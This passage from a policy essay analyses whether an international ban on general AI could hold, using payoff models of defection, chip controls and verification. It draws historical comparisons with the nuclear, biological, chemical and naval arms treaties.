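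These thresholds come from invented payoffs, but Gan finds a similar effect with the much higher risks from the underlying scenario. If a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would not respond to a breakout at first. The leader's threat to respond becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

The temptation to defect also depends on whether the ban is temporary or permanent. In Gan's model, countries that cooperate expect to restart later and share control of advanced AI, so they have more to lose as that control becomes more valuable. If its value doubles from 4 to 8, the critical window rises to 8.9 months and cooperation lasts until about month 11. Under a permanent ban, countries could expect no share. If the payoff from cooperating stayed at 2.5 while the payoffs from racing and breaking out rose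 with the value of control, the critical window would be nearly 20 years. A ban with a credible date or set of conditions for lifting it should therefore be easier to maintain as general AI becomes more valuable.

### Whether a defector would lose the benefits

Several proposals would make the benefits of AI depend on compliance. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests allowing a country to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its system of AI regulation. This follows the model of nuclear trade, but the chip trade is easier to control because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each sensitive nuclear product has 6 to 59.

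Scher and colleagues also treat being allowed to keep using chips under supervision as a reward for joining. If denying chips to outsiders were not enough, members could stop them from renting chips remotely or using AI models over the internet. A member that broke the rules might have to surrender hardware or face sanctions.

A secret defector keeps the whole reward until inspectors catch it, so the critical window in the fourth row of the table is 4.1 months rather than 1.3. The reward still helps, because the defector would lose it if discovered, but about half of the improvement disappears.

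An embargo on chips also works slowly. Scher and colleagues say AI chips last only a few years. If they last four years and a country has bought them at a steady rate, it still has three-quarters of them a year after an embargo begins. Those chips could be enough to finish a breakout. Over several years the loss would be severe, unless the country could make its own chips. China has a growing domestic chip industry, and the draft treaty's restrictions on chip-making equipment reflect a fear that a country might join, build its own supply chain and then leave.

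Switching off existing chips would hurt a defector much sooner. The draft treaty allows for mechanisms that would let its governing council remotely disable chips whose use it could not verify. But the council would begin with only the United States and China as members, so it might struggle to act against either. Scher and colleagues also warn that current technology probably has flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring.

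Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a related idea in *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips. Each chip would need an update every few months, signed by the main parties to the agreement, and would lock itself without one. But a country that had secretly removed the lock from its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. The remedy is to let some of the parties extend the old update, although this also makes it harder to cut off a defector that has an ally among them.

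A model is harder to withdraw from a country that has its own copy than from one that uses it through a foreign data centre, where the owner can close the account. Aarne and Petrie describe hardware that would let a country run a shared model privately, with no way for the supplying country to ever reverse this. A weaker country would want that guarantee before agreeing to fall behind in AI, but a benefit that nobody can withdraw gives it no reason to keep complying.

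How much a defector loses also depends on whether its breakout succeeds. A country with a general agent could use it to replace many of the lawful tools, so losing access to them would matter little. Losing chips would matter more, because the agent would need them. The best rewards for complying are therefore things a defector would still want after succeeding, such as hardware, export markets and raw materials.

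Rewards should also give a country little help with a breakout. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training an AI needs much faster connections between chips than running one. Inspectors could let a country have many chips but only slow cables between them, so that it could serve millions of users but not train a new model. This would do less to prevent a breakout by a country that already had a general agent and only needed to run it.

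Trade sanctions could affect even a country that made its own chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal to certify that countries meet international standards and compares it with the European Union's refusal to admit AI systems that break its rules. The paper argues that if the United States and China adopted a similar arrangement, other countries would have a powerful incentive to sign. The threat would be weaker against the United States or China, since the countries imposing sanctions would also lose one of their largest markets.

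In the payoff model, if a country that inspectors catch faces a penalty of 0.5 as well as having to race, the critical window falls from 6.9 months to 5.4 and cooperation lasts until about month 26. But the penalty works only if other countries impose it, and a defector might expect them to return to normal trade after a year or two.

### How fast detection reduces the reward for cheating first

Verification can also discourage defection by reducing the lead a cheat can build. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that agreements may be politically feasible only if countries can tell whether others are complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that verified rules become more valuable as AI becomes more capable, because the opportunities and risks both grow.

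Aarne and Petrie model the effect of detection directly. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing a race, or of a catastrophe, at zero. The agreement is stable if:

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first defector's chance of winning < 1

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. A country should then defect only if going first gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. That chance should be close to 50%, at least between equals, if its rival notices immediately and starts racing too, but it could be much higher if the rival takes a year to notice.

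The threshold depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, a country should defect when its chance of success is above 56%. If the risk of catastrophe also rises to a third, the threshold returns to 75%.

Better tools change the results of this model much as they change those of Gan's. If they add 0.5 to the value of keeping the agreement and nothing to the value of winning, defecting is not worth the risk even when victory is certain. If they add 0.5 only to the value of winning, the chance of victory needed to justify defecting falls from 74% to 56%. If they add 0.5 to both, it rises to 83%, because a defector that loses the race also loses the tools. Aarne and Petrie concede that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic, since most governments would rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed. Correcting this would make defection more tempting.

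The temptation to defect also depends on whether an agreement relies on chips that report what they are doing or chips that block forbidden uses. If one country found a way around the blocks, its rivals would have to remove the restrictions on their own chips before they could respond, which would give the cheat a longer lead. With chips that only report, everyone could respond at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect reporting to be more stable in most cases, although a single violation could also end such an agreement and start an extremely fast race.

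They consider built-in restrictions better if a country could win, or do catastrophic damage, before anyone could respond. If detection were nearly instant, the country might have to do this within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. That is somewhat easier to imagine now that an AI has broken into a well-defended test network in about five hours, although this is still far from defeating a country.

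The affordable monitoring in Gan's model is much slower, with an initial average detection time of 31 months. It deters a breakout only because a successful one is not much better than cooperation. Fast detection could still work if a government valued success highly, but it would probably need far more intrusive inspections.

The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that neither kind of monitoring would be enough. A country that pauses may become permanently subordinate to one that cheats, while a country caught cheating faces only limited punishment. Since nobody can establish how likely a rival is to cheat, the essay recommends defecting, the choice with the smaller possible regret. It also argues that dangerous research can look like ordinary research until the last moment, so inspectors may have nothing to find.

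A limited punishment can still deter a breakout, but only if detection is likely enough. If an unanswered breakout were worth 100 in Gan's model and the other payoffs stayed the same, inspectors would need a 98.5% chance of discovering it in time, and the critical window would be more than six years. If governments value a breakout that highly, affordable monitoring cannot sustain an agreement, as the essay claims.

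But the conclusion depends on the winner keeping control of its AI, as a commenter on the essay pointed out. With Gan's original payoffs, a lone defector that estimated its risk of catastrophe at 34% instead of 20% would gain nothing from a breakout, even if it were sure nobody would catch it.

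## Earlier bans in which permitted technology kept advancing

Gan's payoffs are invented, but governments have faced real choices like these. Several treaties, including the naval treaty of 1922 and those on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, banned or limited weapons while related legal technology kept improving. To compare them with a ban on general AI, we need to know what stayed legal, whether advances in the legal technology made the restricted weapons easier to get or more valuable, and how governments responded.

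### Civilian nuclear power

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bans every member from having nuclear weapons except the five countries that had tested one before 1967. All members may build reactors. They may also enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, as long as they accept inspections.

Civilian nuclear work overlaps heavily with weapons work. Power reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract for a bomb. A plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for weapons. An energy programme also trains nuclear engineers and gives a government an innocent reason to buy equipment abroad. Civilian progress should therefore make a weapons programme cheaper and faster.

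Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether receiving civilian nuclear help tempts governments to build the bomb. The study used more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful use. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists. In a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann gives the example of India, whose 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a civilian reactor supplied by Canada.

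Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion by asking the narrower question of whether countries with power reactors are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Miller's data have about 6,200 entries, one per country per year from 1954 to 2000.

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with an energy programme | Without one |
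|---|---|---|
| Power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

On the broader definition, countries with energy programmes were more than twice as likely to start seeking weapons, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. There were only 15 starts, four of them in countries with a reactor in operation or under construction, so a single doubtful case matters a great deal. Iran is one such case, because work on its reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began.

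Miller then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an event when the others stay the same. Countries with energy programmes were less likely to seek weapons in seven of nine versions of the model, though no version showed a reliable effect in either direction. In the version that accounted for wealth and industry, having a reactor in operation or under construction multiplied the odds of seeking weapons by 1.4, while having a basic level of industry multiplied them by 7.24. Reactors may therefore appear dangerous mostly because industrial countries are the ones that build them.

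With so few starts, though, a real 40% increase in the odds would be almost impossible to detect, so Miller's results are good evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a modest one.

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. More than 20 countries signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which sought nuclear weapons at some point by Miller's count. Such countries can strengthen the correlation between foreign help and weapons while weakening the correlation between power stations and weapons. In a review of earlier research, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Sagan (2011) judged that scholars still lacked robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power affects the spread of weapons.

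Under a ban on general AI, the spread of published methods and trained engineers would resemble the agreements Fuhrmann studied, because a country keeps both whatever it does next. An AI industry that relies on foreign suppliers and is easy for others to observe would be more like the power stations Miller studied.

Miller attributes the weak link between reactors and weapons to politics. Energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also attract attention. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15% of the time if the country had a reactor in operation or under construction, and 52% of the time if it did not. They overestimated it 48% of the time with a reactor and 15% without. Reactors made the analysts more suspicious but only slightly more accurate, with 37% of assessments correct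 for countries with reactors and 33% for those without.

Suspicion can still deter countries from seeking nuclear weapons. Countries seeking them faced American sanctions in 29% of years if they had a nuclear energy programme, compared with 9% if they did not. Such sanctions can hurt because most countries with nuclear energy programmes depend on foreign fuel. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had working programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

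Taiwan and Sweden both came to depend on the United States for nuclear supplies. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about Taiwan's nuclear programme, most said that Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon generate half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s. Sweden had planned to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of generating power, but its energy programme came to rely on American heavy water and enriched uranium. Using these for weapons would have put its supplies at risk.

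In these cases, lawful technology reduced the temptation to cheat because a country that cheated would have lost it. In the altered version of Gan's game, this kind of benefit extended the agreement the most. But it is hard to tell how much the fuel mattered, because Taiwan and Sweden were both friendly with the United States, and Taiwan also depended on it for military protection and aid.

Other governments still acquired nuclear weapons. Of the nine countries that sought them while they had a nuclear energy programme, four succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), a slightly higher rate than the three of eight that succeeded without one. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it had other priorities.

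A government could also avoid attention by having no nuclear energy programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. In 1983, the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme there and thought Iraq's chances of having a bomb by the 1990s depended on getting a large reactor from abroad. Inspectors who watched only the lawful AI industry could likewise miss a project that had its own chips and staff.

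The restraints Miller describes may be weakening. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that the United States has less influence over other countries' nuclear programmes as its own industry declines. CNAS, a Washington think tank, expects sanctions to become less effective as countries find ways to reduce their impact. The chip trade could also become a weaker restraint if more countries learned to make advanced chips.

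Iran came close to a nuclear weapon through activities it described as civilian. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, by Levite and Dalton, quotes Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary, who called Iran a "threshold state" that could build a weapon soon after choosing to. Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, well above what power reactors need, although the 2015 deal had aimed to keep it at least a year from a bomb. In June 2025, before Iran had built a weapon, Israel and the United States attacked it to stop it from going further, as a later Belfer Center report describes. Under a ban on general AI, a country whose lawful tools brought it within weeks of a general agent might also be attacked, whether or not it intended to build one.

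### Biological weapons and genetic engineering

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons but lets them work on both for medicine, defence and other peaceful purposes, and it has no inspectors. The United States had already ended its own offensive programme in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs.

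The lawful science advanced almost at once. In 1973, American biologists moved genes from another organism into bacteria and showed that the genes still worked there. Soviet scientists had been urging their government to catch up in molecular biology. One of the most influential, Yuri Ovchinnikov, argued that the new methods could produce better weapons. The government responded by greatly expanding a programme it had just agreed to give up. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas tell this history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

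Genetic engineering made biological weapons look more valuable because it might fix some of their faults. An army can protect its soldiers against many natural germs with vaccines or antibiotics, so Soviet researchers tried to create strains that resisted several antibiotics or that existing vaccines could not stop. The same progress also made cheating easier, because foreign scientists published the basic methods, and harder to detect, because a weapons laboratory could look much like a medical one.

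Efforts to detect Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention largely failed. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. British and American diplomats then complained to Moscow in private, while their governments wanted good relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the breach in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

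Unlike Taiwan, the Soviet Union did not depend on a foreign supplier that could shut down its lawful industry. It could therefore cheat and still keep nearly all the benefits of civilian biology, and the penalty for getting caught was small. In the payoff formula, the perceived value gap grew while the cost, the penalty and the chance of being stopped stayed low.

The value of the new weapons is much less certain. Tens of thousands of people worked for many years on the genetic work, but there is little public evidence that it produced anything ready for use in war. A government deciding whether to cheat can rely only on the promises of experts who may want the funding.

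Genetic engineering was probably not the only reason for the Soviet breach. The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme long before 1972, and some of its officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Biology has advanced much further since then, yet most countries able to build such weapons seem not to have built them. Better lawful technology can make a breach more tempting to a government that already wants the weapon, without giving every government a reason to want one.

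### Chemical weapons and better conventional arms

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The civilian chemical industry, which the convention allows under inspection, makes these weapons easier to produce, but improvements in lawful conventional weapons, such as guided bombs, give armies less reason to want them.

The historian Bret Devereaux (2020), in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, argues that strong armies gave up gas mainly because it doesn't suit the way they fight. They rely on speed and surprise, but gas drifts with the wind, may linger on ground they want to cross, and forces their own soldiers into hot, clumsy suits. Masks and suits also protect a prepared enemy. Even in the First World War, when armies fought from fixed trenches for years, gas caused only about 1% of military deaths.

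Precision weapons made gas even less useful. An air force that can put a bomb through the roof of a hangar does not need to cover the whole airfield with nerve agent. In early 1991, an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks without chemical weapons. That May, President George H. W. Bush announced that once the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation.

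Gas is the clearest case of lawful tools shrinking the value gap, although other explanations also fit. Many people regard gas as especially cruel, and a government that uses it can expect to lose support. The strongest armies also have nuclear weapons, or allies that do, so they do not need gas to deter an attack. Each of these reasons would discourage the use of gas, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint comes from better conventional bombs.

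Weaker actors have continued to use chemical weapons. In the 1980s, Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian infantry and Kurdish civilians, violating an older treaty against using gas in war. In August 2013, the Syrian government killed at least several hundred people with the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and handed over its declared stockpile. International investigators later found that it had since used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, and had used sarin again in 2017.

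The Syrian army was short of reliable infantry and had few precision weapons. Gas let it drive people out of cellars and tunnels in districts it could not easily storm. Richer armies had good substitutes, but that did not make gas less valuable to Syria. The value gap depends on which tools an actor has, so permitted AI would remove the temptation to break a ban only for actors that could get it and use it well. The MIRI draft proposes denying chips to countries outside the agreement, so those that still refused to join would have poorer substitutes for a general agent.

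Russia is an exception to this division into strong and weak. In 2024, the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers. Dutch and German intelligence services reported in 2025 that Russia was using chemical agents widely. Russia has plenty of guided missiles, but soldiers in a trench or bunker are hard to kill with explosives, and gas can force them into the open, where drones and artillery can reach them. Small drones, which are lawful, can also drop a gas grenade into a trench. Improvements in lawful weapons had reduced the value of gas in fast-moving wars, but they have made it more useful in a static one.

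### Battleships and aircraft carriers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships, which were battleships and the lighter, faster battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, no country could start a new capital ship for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons. Aircraft carriers had separate limits, but the navies had so few carriers that they could build many more. They could also build any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons until a second treaty capped those too in 1930.

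Navies moved money and shipyard space to what was still legal. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan also converted two capital ships. Over the next two decades, naval aircraft went from fragile biplanes to weapons that could sink any ship. In December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft crippled the American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Three days later, land-based Japanese planes sank a British battleship and a battlecruiser at sea.

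The permitted substitutes lowered the value of the restricted ships too late to save the treaty. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later. Its naval leaders resented having to accept 60% of the American tonnage, and most still expected a great battle between battleships to decide a war in the Pacific. In 1937, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. Its designers hoped the United States would be slow to match it, because a ship that large could not fit through the Panama Canal. American aircraft sank the *Yamato* in 1945, before it played a decisive part in any battle.

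American and British admirals made much the same judgement as the Japanese, and both countries also began new battleships in 1937. The value of a battleship had probably been falling for years, but naval staffs did not believe it until they saw the results in war. A ban on general AI could fail in the same way. Tools might already do nearly everything a government wants while its advisers still believe that only a general agent could win the next war. Without a lawful way to test that belief, they might hold it for a long time.

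Some permitted ships also made it easier to leave the treaty system. Japan built its *Mogami*-class cruisers with 6-inch guns to stay within the 1930 limits, but designed them to take larger ones. It replaced the 6-inch guns with 8-inch guns soon after the limits ended. It also built support ships that it could quickly convert into aircraft carriers. A government could likewise design lawful data centres so that they could run general agents at short notice.

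Japan's exit is a poor test of secret cheating, because Japan left openly and gave the notice the treaty required. Politics also played a large part. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations in 1933, and officers who opposed the treaties had gained power within the navy. Leaving also freed the United States, a much richer rival, from the same limits. In 1940, Congress voted to expand the American fleet by about 70%, an increase Japan could not match.

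### How far the comparison goes

Four cases are too few to say how often better lawful technology strengthens or weakens a ban. These four are also among the best known, partly because somebody broke or left the agreement. Bans that hold without incident, such as the 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people, get less attention. That ban has lasted while lawful lasers have become much cheaper and more powerful. Undiscovered breaches are missing too, and the Soviet programme might have stayed secret if a scientist had not defected.

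The cases can show that each effect is possible but cannot isolate it, because political conditions and military threats changed at the same time as the technology. Miller's study separates these causes best because it compares many countries over many years, but even its result is based on only 15 decisions.

General AI also differs from all these weapons because it can help build its own successor. Miller argues that sanctions can work by slowing a weapons programme, which leaves time for a new leader to take over or for the country's security to improve. A two-year delay would be worth much less against a project whose AI was doing more and more of the research, unless the sanctions also cut off the project's supply of chips.

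The other large difference is that general AI would have much more civilian value. Countries that gave up nuclear bombs, nerve gas or battleships lost almost nothing that their citizens would have bought, and the nuclear treaty still allowed nuclear power. The potential cheats were governments that wanted security or prestige. A general agent could also design drugs, run factories and make its owner rich, so firms, finance ministries and armies would all want one.

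That civilian value would also give governments an excuse for breaking the ban. India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" when several governments were studying whether nuclear blasts could dig canals or release natural gas. Few people found the description convincing, because hardly anyone needed to dig a canal with nuclear blasts. A government caught running a general agent could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was looking for a cure for cancer.
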